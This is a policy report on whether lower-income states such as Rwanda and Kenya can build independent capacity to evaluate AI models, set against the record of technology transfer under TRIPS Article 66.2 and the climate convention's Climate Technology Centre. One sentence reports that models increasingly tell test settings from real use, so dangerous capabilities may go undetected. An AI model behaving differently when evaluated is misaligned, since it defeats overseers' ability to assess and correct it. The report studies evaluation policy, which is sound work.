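# Can AI safety evaluation capacity be transferred to lower-income states?

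## What evaluating an AI model requires, and what technology transfer means

AI model evaluation is the structured testing of an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models are based in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and the government bodies that test such models are mostly in rich countries. Most other states use the models but cannot test them independently. Some poorer states now want to be able to, and foreign governments, companies and foundations have begun to offer help. For decades, trade and climate treaties have included promises to help developing countries acquire technology, and most of those promises have disappointed. How far that record applies to AI depends on what a state needs to evaluate a model and which of those things one country can transfer to another.

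In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, committed $50 million in money, technology and technical support to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary-care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). More than 50 Rwandan clinics will try the tools, according to Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026). The tools are appealing because Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number. Rwanda's health ministry might want to determine for itself whether a model's advice is safe for Rwandan patients, rather than take the developer's word.

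### One evaluation, step by step

Much of this work has a precedent in Rwanda. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions from community health workers, who have narrow training and often provide the first care a patient gets. Digital Umuganda, a technology company in Kigali, built the software and worked with PATH, an international health non-profit.

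An evaluation begins with the choice of a risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government AI testers in nine countries and the European Union. Its guide for new evaluators, *Best Practice*, advises them to decide why they are testing and define exactly what they will measure before they pick a test. The Rwandan team chose the risk that a model gives a health worker advice that is wrong, harmful or useless in local conditions. Another ministry might worry more about leaks of patient data, or about models giving help with weapons, and states and funders disagree about which risks deserve the money. Whoever chooses has to know both the clinics and the usual ways in which models fail, so a state needs suitable staff first.

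Then somebody has to build the test or adapt one. Models do very well on the American medical licensing exam, but its questions differ from those a health worker asks in Kinyarwanda from a village with few drugs and diagnostic tests. So 101 health workers in four districts recorded 7,143 typical cases on a phone app. Six nurses rejected 1,534, for instance because they were incomplete or inaudible, and linguists checked the transcripts and translations of the other 5,609. Hardly anyone outside Rwanda could have done this work. The team published 524 of the cases and gave the full set to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, the agency that carries out the health ministry's programmes. They did this so that Rwandans would benefit from the data, but leaving most cases unpublished also protects the test. Developers may train later models on any questions they find online, and a model that has already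 seen the questions scores higher than it should.

The team got access to all five models fairly easily. It reached four through paid interfaces, which answer questions but don't show how the model works internally. The fifth, Meditron-70B, is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, and Digital Umuganda ran it on two rented graphics processors. Testing a model before release or with its safeguards off requires deeper access that only the developer can grant.

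Running the test is mostly careful bookkeeping. Free software such as Inspect and Moonshot sends the questions, handles errors and keeps the logs. The wording of a prompt can change a score, so evaluators try out wordings on one part of the questions and report results only from another. The Network counts mixing the two among the most common and consequential mistakes. It also warns that two companies can serve nominally the same model with materially different capabilities, so the records have to include the provider and version.

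Grading was harder for the Rwandan team. Six senior doctors scored the answers on 11 criteria, including possible harm and fit with local conditions, at $9.17 per assessment. The best two models averaged about 4.5 points out of 5 in English. All five models outscored the Rwandan doctors and nurses who answered the same questions, apparently in part because the graders liked fuller answers. Scores were 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, and Meditron's output in that language was unusable. The price of grading becomes a problem once the tool is in use. Rutunda and colleagues estimated that checking one answer per working day from each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of that price.

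Other AI models could do the grading instead. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Rwandan answers. The most expensive grader, Claude Opus 4.1, cost about 12 cents per answer and matched the doctors on only four of the 11 criteria. Nearly every AI grader gave nearly every answer full marks on demographic bias, while the Rwandan doctors saw some bias. For now, a ministry that drops its human graders would lose the judgements for which it most needs local people, though better prompts than the simple ones used in the study might narrow the difference.

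A good score does not establish that the test measured the right thing, as two studies from Kenya illustrate. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, ran a similar test with scenarios from 145 Kenyan nurses. Five models beat Kenyan doctors on nine of 11 criteria, though more than half of those doctors had under a year of experience. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a randomised trial with real patients in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private chain in and around Nairobi. Half the clinicians had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that checked their notes as they typed and flagged likely errors. Reviewers rated those clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher, but treatment failed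 for a similar share of patients in both groups, 2.2% with the assistant and 2.0% without it. After statistical adjustment, the result favoured the assistant but was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, so it may well have missed a smaller benefit. A ministry that had only the question-and-answer scores would have expected a much larger benefit to patients.

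Two other problems make test results a less reliable guide to how a model will perform in the clinic. First, the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Second, models change, and Agweyu and colleagues present their own result as a measurement of one version at one time. The ministry therefore has to test again when the developer replaces the model, and a single grant will not pay for repeated testing.

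Finally, someone has to be able to act on the result. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the Penda assistant fell outside its remit and did not review it. An ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission approved the trial as research. If the trial had found harm, the board's decision would have left it poorly placed to order the tool's withdrawal.

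Evaluation capacity is the sum of what these steps use: staff, computing power, tools, model access, legal authority and a steady budget. People tend to think of computing power first, but for a test like the Rwandan one it is the cheap part. Mwaniki and colleagues paid between $3.86 and $8.68 for each model's complete set of answers to about 500 scenarios, less than the price of one expert assessment in Rwanda. (Tests of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or work alone for hours, are another matter.)

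### Independent of whom?

The ministry wanted its own answer, which usually means one that does not come from the developer. Penda Health first studied its assistant together with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits and found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked at OpenAI. Physicians from outside the project graded the visits, which partly addresses the concern about independence. But when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also graded visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% and 22%. An evaluation can also depend on a developer through the tools it uses. Rutunda's team began with Digital Umuganda's own translation software, found that linguists had to correct most of its output, and switched to GPT-4o, one of the models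 under test. Linguists reviewed every translation, so this probably did not distort the scores, but it shows how hard it is to keep a developer's products out of an evaluation of that developer.

An evaluator can be independent of the developer and still depend on a donor. The Gates Foundation paid for the Kenyan trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and is also OpenAI's partner in Horizon 1000. The investigators published a null result on their main outcome, which counts strongly in their favour. A donor is more likely to influence which studies happen at all. Bilal Mateen, a researcher at PATH, is an author of the trial, both benchmark studies and the study of AI graders, so the results of these four papers are less independent of one another than they may appear.

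Independence from the state's own government gets the least attention. A ministry that has announced a rollout has reasons to want a good result. In the Rwandan study, the head of the state's community health programme recommended the participating health workers and is also a co-author. Without such help the study might not have happened, but a patient or a member of parliament could reasonably prefer an evaluator whom the ministry cannot overrule, such as a regulator or a university. In a poor country these kinds of independence conflict, because an institute that refuses money from developers and donors will normally depend on its own government for funding.

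### What counts as technology transfer

Technology transfer here means the movement of equipment, designs, skills and ways of organising work from those who have them to others who can then use them unaided. The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, obliges developed countries to encourage technology transfer to the poorest members but does not define the term. Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs?*, found that only five of the 22 governments that reported on this duty offered a definition. She pointed out that without one, a government can apply the term to almost anything it already does. The most useful definition was in New Zealand's reports, which took four modes of transfer from a United Nations definition. These modes fit AI evaluation fairly well.

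| Mode of transfer | What it would be in AI evaluation | Component of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Graphics processors, or paid time on them | Computing power |
| Skills, including management | People who can design a test, run it and interpret it | Staff |
| Designs and documents | Test sets, grading criteria, software, written guides | Tools |
| Production arrangements, the links within which people operate a technology | Standing agreements with developers and with other institutes | Model access |

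The table does not include legal authority or a steady budget. A foreign adviser can draft a law, but only the state can pass and enforce it. A donor can pay salaries for three years, but someone else has to pay them after that. So a state could receive everything in the four modes and still be unable to stop a deployment.

The word "unaided" distinguishes transfer from technical assistance, which is expert advice, studies or training that may or may not leave lasting capacity. A foreign team that evaluates a model for the ministry and takes the code with it when it leaves has provided assistance. Transfer has occurred if Rwandan staff can repeat the test on next year's model without help.

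Three further ideas help explain why so much assistance stops short of that. One is tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone experienced and cannot fully write down. In its guide, the Network advises evaluators to read through transcripts for signs that a model misread its instructions or refused a task without saying so. Someone who has read thousands of transcripts will often see at once that a low score comes from a formatting error rather than a lack of knowledge, while a newcomer with the same guide may well report the score as it is. The guide also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret results, which are probably the parts of the job where experience matters most.

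Absorptive capacity is the recipient's existing ability to take in, adapt and maintain the technology it receives. The Rwandan study could collect spoken cases because the company Digital Umuganda already had a speech-recognition model for Kinyarwanda and knew linguists who had worked on such projects. A country with the same grant and foreign partners but no such company would have started several years behind.

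The last is additionality, which is whether a promise led to anything that would not have happened without it. Moon reviewed 292 programmes that rich countries had reported under the TRIPS duty and found that only one country, Sweden, had explicitly tied a programme to it. The other programmes may have been useful, but nobody could show that the treaty had caused them, and many looked like ordinary aid. The same doubt applies to any AI training scheme that a donor might have funded anyway.

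### Which countries, and how far behind

Promises of technology transfer apply to different groups of countries. Lower-income states are those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, based on national income per person. The least developed countries (LDCs) are a narrower group, which the United Nations lists based on income, health, education and economic vulnerability. Rwanda is an LDC. Kenya and India are lower-income states but not LDCs, so the TRIPS duty does not extend to them, though both have done more than most lower-income states to set up official work on AI safety.

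"Global South" is looser than either term. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, follows the International Monetary Fund in using it for emerging markets and developing economies, which include China and Brazil but not Singapore. Some lists of AI safety institutes in the Global South include Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world per person, so their totals are poor evidence of what Rwanda or Kenya could do.

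The gap is wide on any definition. About 75% of the world's GPU clusters are in the United States and 15% in China, according to figures Dias cites, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models. India initially allocated about $2 million to AI trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, while the British AI safety institute received $65 million in 2025 and the American one $82 million. These budgets probably overstate the gap in staff, because statisticians are paid less in Delhi than in London, but they do not overstate the gap in computing time, which costs an Indian institute about as much as a British one.

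## The TRIPS Agreement: a duty to encourage transfer to the poorest countries

Governments spent much of the 1970s and 1980s negotiating a draft International Code of Conduct on the Transfer of Technology but, according to Moon, never agreed on it. The TRIPS Agreement of 1994 did put a duty to encourage transfer into a binding treaty, but it provided no money for this, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fund for recipients' added costs. The record of TRIPS therefore helps indicate how much a legal duty achieves without funding.

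### The bargain of 1994

TRIPS came out of the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires WTO members to protect patents, copyright and other intellectual property to a common minimum standard. Companies in rich countries owned most of what the agreement would protect. Countries that mainly bought or copied technology could expect to pay more for it, and they hoped for easier access to it in return. Article 7 lists technology transfer among the agreement's objectives, and the WTO has said on its website that developing countries see transfer as part of the bargain.

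The least developed countries (LDCs) took little part in the talks. Watal and Caminero (2018), in *Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement*, name only Bangladesh, Tanzania and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) as participants, and only in the early stages. Both authors worked in the WTO's intellectual property division. In November 1989 Bangladesh presented the LDCs' demands for exemption from the new rules, technical assistance in preparing for them, and provisions to ensure that technology reached LDCs. The agreement met most of these demands, at least on paper.

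A month later, Brazil went further and asked that patent owners themselves be obliged to contribute to transfer through more favourable licences. Rich countries had little sympathy for such demands from large developing countries, because they wanted stronger patents mainly for those countries' markets. The LDCs' request was easier to grant, probably because it put the duty on governments rather than patent owners and because little trade was at stake.

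The exemption has arguably been worth more to LDCs than the promise of technology. WTO members have extended it repeatedly, and for medicines it runs until January 2033. The poorest countries have therefore not yet had to meet most of their obligations under the agreement, which weakens the complaint that they gave up something for nothing. Delay is also one of the few forms of leverage they have, and Zambia used it in 2001. Its delegate argued that if the promised incentives did not help LDCs build a technological base, LDCs might be unable to apply the agreement in 2006 as planned and would need more time. WTO members seem to have accepted this link in 2013, when they extended the exemption and cited LDCs' need for flexibility to create such a base.

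### What Article 66.2 requires

The duty is a single sentence, Article 66.2. Its wording settles some questions and leaves others open.

| Words of the article | What they settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "Developed country Members" | Rich countries owe the duty | Which countries count as developed, since WTO members classify themselves |
| "shall provide" | The duty is binding and has no end date | How much is enough |
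| "incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" | Governments must give companies, universities and other bodies at home a reason to act | What counts as an incentive |
| "for the purpose of promoting and encouraging" | The incentive must aim at transfer, but transfer need not follow | How a government shows its purpose |
| "technology transfer" | The technology need not be patented | What transfer means |
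| "to least-developed country Members" | Only LDCs that belong to the WTO benefit | Whether programmes that also cover other countries count |
| "in order to enable them to create a sound and viable technological base" | The incentives should serve lasting capacity | How anyone would measure it |

The duty is to provide incentives, so a government could offer its companies tax relief for investing in LDCs, find that no company took it up, and still argue that it had complied. Moon mentions a stricter reading, under which the incentives also have to work. No WTO ruling had settled the point when Watal and Caminero wrote in 2018. LDCs could have asked for a ruling, but none had brought a case by the time of Moon's 2008 study, and she thought a case unlikely because the outcome was unpredictable.

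It is unclear how many countries count as developed and so owe the duty. Moon tried two definitions. Of the 30 countries that then belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich states, 21 had filed at least one report on their efforts to encourage transfer. Of the 60 countries that the World Bank classed as high-income, only about a third had. The climate treaty is more precise because it lists the countries that must promote transfer. It also mentions financing the transfer.

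Because the meaning of "technology transfer" is vague, Japan and Australia could count help with protecting patents towards their duty. Japan told the TRIPS Council, the WTO body in which members oversee the agreement, that strengthening intellectual property protection in LDCs is an effective way to promote transfer, and Australia took a similar view. Companies may be more willing to bring technology to a country where they can protect it. But patent protection was what developing countries conceded in the TRIPS bargain, so Japan and Australia were treating help with that concession as part of what those countries received in return.

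### From Haiti's question to the 2026 decision

The TRIPS Council ignored Article 66.2 for its first few years. Bangladesh mentioned the article in passing in September 1997 and got no immediate response. The article first appeared on the agenda in December 1998, and apparently only as part of a deal that also put a provision on patent filings up for review. Haiti, the only LDC to speak at that meeting, asked how developed countries were implementing it.

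New Zealand answered first, and the United States, Japan, the European Communities (now the European Union) and several others followed in 1999 and 2000. Their reports mostly described the work of aid agencies. When the WTO secretariat summarised the first round in 2000, it could not tell whether most of the information concerned LDCs or developing countries generally, and only seven members had mentioned LDCs at all.

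Zambia's delegate, Edward Chisanga, then pursued the subject for three years. He wanted to know which technologies each incentive had transferred and how, why some incentives worked better than others, and how LDCs could influence the choice of field. He also argued that a country should be able to point to a specific law, policy or regulation that implemented the article, as it would for any other treaty obligation. The United States replied that a member already in compliance did not have to do anything new.

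LDCs also asked for the terms on which companies had transferred technology. The European Communities called this impossible. Nobody keeps a public list of the world's licensing agreements, much know-how passes informally between branches of one company, and companies treat the rest as confidential. These obstacles are real, but they also prevent outsiders from checking the most important information about a transfer, including its price and restrictions.

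In 2001, ministers in Doha ordered the Council to set up a monitoring mechanism, which it adopted in February 2003. Developed countries must submit a detailed report every third year and updates in the years between. They must describe each incentive, the agency that offers it, who is eligible and whatever they know about how it works in practice. The mechanism mentions the type of technology transferred and the terms of the transfer only as examples of this practical information. The Council was supposed to review the mechanism after three years but had not done so by 2018. It has also not carried out the general review of TRIPS that Article 71.1 requires, according to *Towards a Development Oriented TRIPS Review Under Article 71.1* (2026).

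Since 2008 the secretariat has also held workshops, usually half a day long, at which rich countries present their programmes and LDCs ask questions. The workshops allowed fuller discussion than the Council's meetings but did not settle the dispute. In its *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018), the LDC Group complained that many reported programmes still went to other countries and that many of those for LDCs transferred no technology. It asked the Council to restrict the reports to incentives for LDCs and to discuss what counts as an incentive. It also suggested royalties for companies that transfer technology to LDCs and conditions in government contracts for work there.

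The General Council, the WTO's highest body between ministerial conferences, had raised that question with the TRIPS Council 18 years earlier, in October 2000, when it asked the TRIPS Council to consider drawing up an illustrative list of incentives. The LDC delegations promised a draft but had not produced one by April 2001, when they were busy with negotiations over patents on medicines. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026) records that a list came before the TRIPS Council in April 2026. It came from the G-90, a group of developing and least developed members, and its title describes the incentives as "non-binding" and "voluntary". South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) welcomed the proposal as a constructive way to revive the article.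 The proposal is modest, since the article itself is binding. The WTO decides by consensus, so the proponents probably judged that a stronger text had no chance.

Ministers did not settle the matter at their conference in Yaoundé in March 2026, and the chair of the General Council suggested further talks. In July the General Council adopted a decision on technology transfer to LDCs under TRIPS, according to the WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026). In EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), the European Union said it could support the draft as a "useful foundation for continuing work in the TRIPS Council". That suggests the decision mostly sent the subject back to the TRIPS Council rather than defining what counts as an incentive.

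The Council held its annual review of the reports on 12 and 13 November 2026. The secretariat presented a tool for searching and filtering the reports, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). Members highlighted programmes in fields such as cybersecurity, digital health records and fish farming, along with workshops on intellectual property. The tool makes it easier to find the programmes that concern one country, but it can only return what the reporting governments chose to write.

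### What the reports contain

Moon was looking for additionality, which she could not observe directly. Instead she listed what one would expect to see if developed countries were complying in good faith, such as regular reports from all of them and incentives aimed specifically at LDCs, and checked the reports for it. She read every report from 1999 to 2007, 56 documents with 830 pages in all. For each country she recorded five things:

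- which reports it had submitted
- the funding for each programme, where the report gave a figure
- the target country, and whether it was an LDC and a WTO member
- whether the programme was technical
- whether it involved a transfer of skills, knowledge or technology

Of the 292 programmes in the reports, 90 specifically targeted LDCs in the WTO, and 64 of those (22% of the total) involved technology transfer. Including LDCs outside the WTO raises the count to 84, or 29% of the total.

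Many of the others fail for obvious reasons. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, although none of the countries it targeted was an LDC. Germany reported an investment programme that it said gave LDCs no special advantages. Australia listed about $300 million of governance assistance without identifying any technology in it, and Ireland said it was not involved in technology transfer.

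The 22% would be lower under a stricter definition of transfer, which would exclude some of the scholarships, primary education support and intellectual property training that Moon counted. Governments also had an incentive to report anything that might qualify. The percentage measures the share of reported programmes that were relevant, not how much technology moved. A government that padded its report with irrelevant aid projects would lower the percentage without helping LDCs any less. The size of the 64 programmes is also unclear, because only half of all the reported programmes came with a funding figure, and those figures often covered whole aid budgets. The European Union, for example, cited €3.9 billion of private-sector investment finance without indicating how much of it involved technology or LDCs.

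Moon's case on additionality therefore rests mostly on a lack of evidence that the duty changed anything. Without figures from before 1995, she could not show that it had no effect. But if the effect had been large, there would probably be more evidence of it than one Swedish programme that mentioned the duty.

Watal and Caminero reviewed the years from 2003 to 2016 and found that reporting had improved after her study, but it remained patchy. The Council would have received 490 reports if every developed member, including each European Union state, had reported every year. It received 239, though this overstates the failure if the Union's joint reports covered states that filed nothing separately. The reports mentioned 27 of the WTO's LDC members in 2003 and 35 in 2016. Programmes on the environment and water were the largest group in 2016, followed by public health and then intellectual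 property.

Some of the entries are good examples of transfer. Canada reported a project in Uganda that taught a local technical organisation methods for gravity-fed water supply. A Swiss body connected companies with partners in poorer countries for projects such as mango processing in Burkina Faso and coffee processing in Zambia. The Swiss scheme is close to the incentive for domestic companies that Article 66.2 describes. The Canadian project looks more like ordinary aid, yet it may have transferred more skill. The programmes that fit a strict reading of the article are therefore not necessarily the ones that help most. Other entries are hard to justify as technology transfer on any reading, such as the European Union's support for elections in Zambia.

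Two WTO documents give different counts of the programmes for the 2018 to 2020 reporting cycle. In a submission to a United Nations panel, the WTO secretariat counted over 754 programmes in 25 reports and noted that every LDC in the WTO benefited from some of them (WTO, 2023). *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, a staff review of the same years by van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023), analysed 708. The larger count includes fields such as construction, transport, manufacturing, metrology and mining, which are missing from the staff review's seven categories and probably account for the 46 or so extra programmes.

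Both figures are far above the 292 programmes Moon counted over nine years, but this is poor evidence that rich countries are doing more. Moon counted each programme once, whereas Watal and Caminero warn that their totals include projects that governments reported year after year. The later totals may have the same problem. Reports have also become more detailed, so a government can now list long-running programmes it had never mentioned before.

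The secretariat did not survey LDCs about what they wanted until 2021, and 18 of them replied over three rounds. Of the kinds of incentive that rich countries had reported, they most widely valued joint research that governments sponsor and fund. This makes sense if much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, since joint research has people from both countries work on the same problem. It is also one of the more expensive incentives, and the article does not oblige any country to offer it.

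### Transfer through the market

A defender of TRIPS could reply that the agreement was meant to spread technology mainly through stronger patents, which would work on their own, rather than through Article 66.2. A company is more willing to take its technology abroad if it can stop others from copying it. There is good evidence for this in some countries. Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006), in *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?*, followed American multinationals through patent reforms in 16 countries between 1982 and 1999. After a reform, foreign affiliates paid their parent companies more in royalties for technology, and the increase exceeded 30% where the parent had relied heavily on patents. The affiliates also spent more on research, which suggests that they were receiving new technology and not just paying more for the same technology.

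The 16 countries included Brazil, China, Mexico and Thailand, and none of them was an LDC. They had factories that could use the technology and customers who could pay for the products. China could also demand technology from foreign companies in exchange for access to its market, with or without a treaty. The results are hard to extend to Niger or Haiti, where a foreign company may have no affiliate to send technology to. Moon expected very little technology to reach the poorest countries through the market unless governments added incentives, which is presumably why TRIPS has a separate article for LDCs.

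In one well-known case, an LDC gained technology because it did not yet have to enforce patents. After India introduced patents on medicines, an Indian generic company began producing newer HIV drugs in Uganda, where the exemption for LDCs still applied. Watal and Caminero suggest that this exemption may be one of the major incentives for transfer to LDCs. If so, the LDCs' most useful source of technology in this field was another developing country, which had no duty under Article 66.2 to encourage transfer.

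The market is even less likely to transfer the capacity to evaluate AI. A multinational gains when its affiliate learns to make its product, but an AI developer earns nothing directly when a health ministry learns to find faults in its model. Some developers may still help for reputational reasons or to win a government contract, but a patent law would give them no additional reason to do so.

### Who was supposed to check

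Rich countries have made three main replies to the LDCs' complaints. One is that companies own most technology, so governments cannot ensure its transfer. This is true, and Article 66.2 already allows for it by asking governments to offer companies incentives. Governments often subsidise, insure and lend to companies for other purposes. Australia itself once told the Council that funding enterprises and institutions was possibly among the most effective ways to meet the article's aims. The reply explains why an incentive might not lead to transfer, but it does not excuse a government for failing to offer one.

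Developed countries also argue that programmes they already had can satisfy the duty. This may well be legally right, because Article 66.2 does not require the incentives to be new. But it does require their purpose to be promoting transfer to least developed countries (LDCs), and a programme open to the whole world on equal terms can hardly have been designed for that. Regional programmes are harder to judge. The European Union has argued that many of its programmes cover LDCs and their neighbours together, and that reporting only the LDC part would be misleading. A regional programme may also be a cheaper way to help a small country.

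Whatever the legal answer, LDCs have gained nothing, except perhaps information, from a duty that existing aid already satisfies. Watal and Caminero say in a footnote that it is difficult to tell what extra steps developed countries have taken because of the article, and allow that at worst it has only made existing incentives more transparent.

The remaining reply is that LDCs seldom commented on the reports. In 2002 the American delegate asked why the existing system was inadequate when he had received no questions or comments from LDCs about the reports. At the first annual review, in November 2003, the delegate from Bangladesh said that the reports did not meet basic requirements. The American delegate asked her which part of the United States report she meant and offered to meet her. She never answered, according to Watal and Caminero, and later reviews produced little more than general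 complaints.

This is less damaging than it sounds, given what the delegations had to read. The reports came from many countries in different formats, often after the deadline of one month before the meeting. The governments that wrote them had themselves struggled to collect the material from numerous agencies. An LDC's delegation in Geneva usually has to cover many WTO bodies and several United Nations agencies as well. Moon read all 830 pages, but she was a doctoral researcher with a fellowship and this was her project. A diplomat with a dozen other committees could not have done the same, let alone found out what had happened to each project at home.

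In 2011 the LDCs proposed a standard table for the reports, with 14 entries for each programme, including its budget, the type of technology, and the outcome. Watal and Caminero find it significant that the LDCs addressed the relatively easy question of format rather than the content of the incentives. But a common format is a sensible request if the immediate problem is that nobody can get through the reports. Some rich countries at first questioned such a rigid framework. By 2016 most reporting members largely followed it, though Norway and the United States kept their own formats.

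Lack of time was only part of the problem, since even reports that arrived on time often went unread before the workshops. Some delegations did prepare questions in advance, but there was little reaction to the written answers. More seriously, by 2018 no LDC had told the Council of any on-the-ground assessment of whether a reported programme had transferred technology. A search tool or a better format cannot replace such an assessment. Someone has to visit the factory or laboratory a few years later and see whether the staff can run the equipment without help, and no one had a budget for this.

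Silence can also weaken an LDC's legal position. Watal and Caminero suggest that if no LDC rejects a report, the presumption may favour the country that submitted it. That presumption would rest on the silence of the countries least able to check the reports. Progress had depended heavily on people like Chisanga, whom the American delegate thanked personally when the Council adopted the 2003 decision. A small delegation that loses one such person may no longer be able to follow the subject.

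AI evaluation has the same problem in a more technical form. A health ministry that receives a developer's safety report, or a foreign institute's test results, needs someone who can tell which claims the tests support and which tests are missing. Publishing more documents helps only a ministry that has such a person. Governments might place reporting duties on AI developers or donors, but these would not replace evaluation capacity, because checking the reports takes some of the same skills.

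Watal and Caminero propose that LDCs ask outside agencies to help them assess the programmes, and perhaps request this help from rich countries under Article 67 of TRIPS, which covers technical assistance. In that case, rich countries would be paying for the assessment of their own programmes, which is better than no assessment but not very independent. Moon would have universities and non-governmental organisations monitor the annual reports, and they would also need funding.

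## The Climate Technology Centre and Network: advice on a small budget

The 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change goes further than TRIPS on technology transfer by asking rich countries to help pay for it, rather than just to offer their companies incentives. Its members later set up the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), to which any developing country can apply for help. How well the CTCN has worked matters because there is now a proposal for an AI centre on the same model.

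### What the convention promised

Article 4.5 requires listed developed countries to take "all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of environmentally sound technologies and know-how, or access to them. It covers all developing countries, not just the least developed. It also calls on the developed countries to support the technologies and skills that developing countries already have, which is close to what this report calls absorptive capacity.

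The duty to "finance" is the important part of the article, but the words "as appropriate" weaken it considerably. The article sets no amount or deadline, so each government can decide for itself what is appropriate. The list of countries that owe the duty is also out of date, since it consists mainly of those that were rich in 1992. It omits China and South Korea, though South Korea now hosts one of the CTCN's offices and helps with some projects for free.

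Under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments will depend on whether developed countries deliver the promised money and technology, which gives developing countries leverage. This link is written into the treaty, whereas Zambia's delegate had to improvise one under TRIPS.

This leverage is worth most to countries with large emissions. If India slows its switch to clean energy because support hasn't arrived, everyone is worse off, but hardly anyone outside Burundi will notice if Burundi does the same. A small state that wants help with AI evaluation has similarly little leverage, unless it has users or data that a developer wants badly.

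### From lists of needs to a centre

For almost a decade there was little in place to carry out the promise. In 2001, at a conference in Marrakesh, governments agreed on a framework that started with technology needs assessments. In these, a country chooses the sectors that matter most to it, ranks the technologies that could help, identifies the obstacles to them and writes an action plan. This is a sensible way to begin, because the recipient decides what it wants before anyone offers to supply it, but the plan comes with no money.

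Under the Poznan strategic programme of 2008, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that serves several environmental treaties, put $50 million into needs assessments and pilot projects. The programme later paid for partnerships between the CTCN and regional development banks. The partnerships led to limited cooperation, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026), a review of the CTCN that the convention's secretariat commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In the same years, rich countries were buying carbon credits from projects in developing countries, and some of those projects brought technology with them.

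At Cancún in 2010, governments created the Technology Mechanism, which has two parts. The Technology Executive Committee gives policy advice, and the CTCN does the practical work. Developing countries had also wanted the Cancún agreement to cover patents, but rich countries refused, and the text omits patents. The CTCN opened in 2013 under two United Nations bodies, the Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). UNEP now manages it alone.

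The Centre is a small secretariat. The Network consists of companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that can bid for the Centre's projects. It had 975 members at the end of 2025 (CTCN, 2026).

The climate convention does better than TRIPS on additionality because the CTCN clearly exists because of a treaty, although its donors might otherwise have spent the same money on other climate aid. The CTCN must also undergo an independent review every four or five years, unlike the programmes that governments report under TRIPS.

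The Green Climate Fund, the largest climate fund and one of the main channels for needs assessments, paid for 11 that were completed in 2022, but only four in 2023 and one each in 2024 and 2025. UNFCCC attributes the fall to a change of strategy at UNEP and to a new rule at the fund, which now requires a country to provide a national strategy before it will pay for preparatory work. A poor country can therefore lose access to this first step because a funder has changed its procedures.

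### One request, from the ministry to the follow-up

The CTCN helped Burundi, an LDC, with a flood barrier that people fill with water. They can put it up quickly to hold back a flood, and because it is vapour-tight, it can also store water for a drought. The project was part of a programme that the CTCN ran with money from the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change. The programme supported 25 pilot projects in 23 countries between 2020 and 2025.

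A request to the CTCN has to come through the country's focal point (officially its "national designated entity"), typically an official or a small unit in a ministry. A town that floods every year, or a university with an idea for a barrier, has to persuade the focal point first. The focal point then has to bring the relevant ministries together and write a convincing request, and should ideally monitor the project after the consultants have left. In Ernst & Young's survey, most focal points understood their job, but they overwhelmingly said they lacked the money and materials to do it. The previous review found much the same.

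The CTCN has begun to offer focal points logistical support, for instance to meet national institutions or monitor a finished project. In 2025 it received applications from Cambodia, Chile, Kenya, Lesotho, Somalia and Sudan. This is a useful start, but a focal point with no staff has to find time to apply for this support as well.

The Centre next checks the request against criteria that its Advisory Board revised in 2024. The project should bring the country clear benefits and fit its national plans. The new criteria also narrowed the kinds of request countries can make. If the request passes, the Centre and the country design the project, and Network members usually bid to carry it out.

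Much of the waiting happens at the CTCN, which had 133 unfinished projects at the end of 2025. Of these, 17 were under review, 54 were in design or out to tender, and 62 were under way. The CTCN finished 29 projects that year, and at that pace the 133 would take about four and a half years. That estimate somewhat overstates the backlog, because about 20 of the 133 belonged to a new programme that only started in April.

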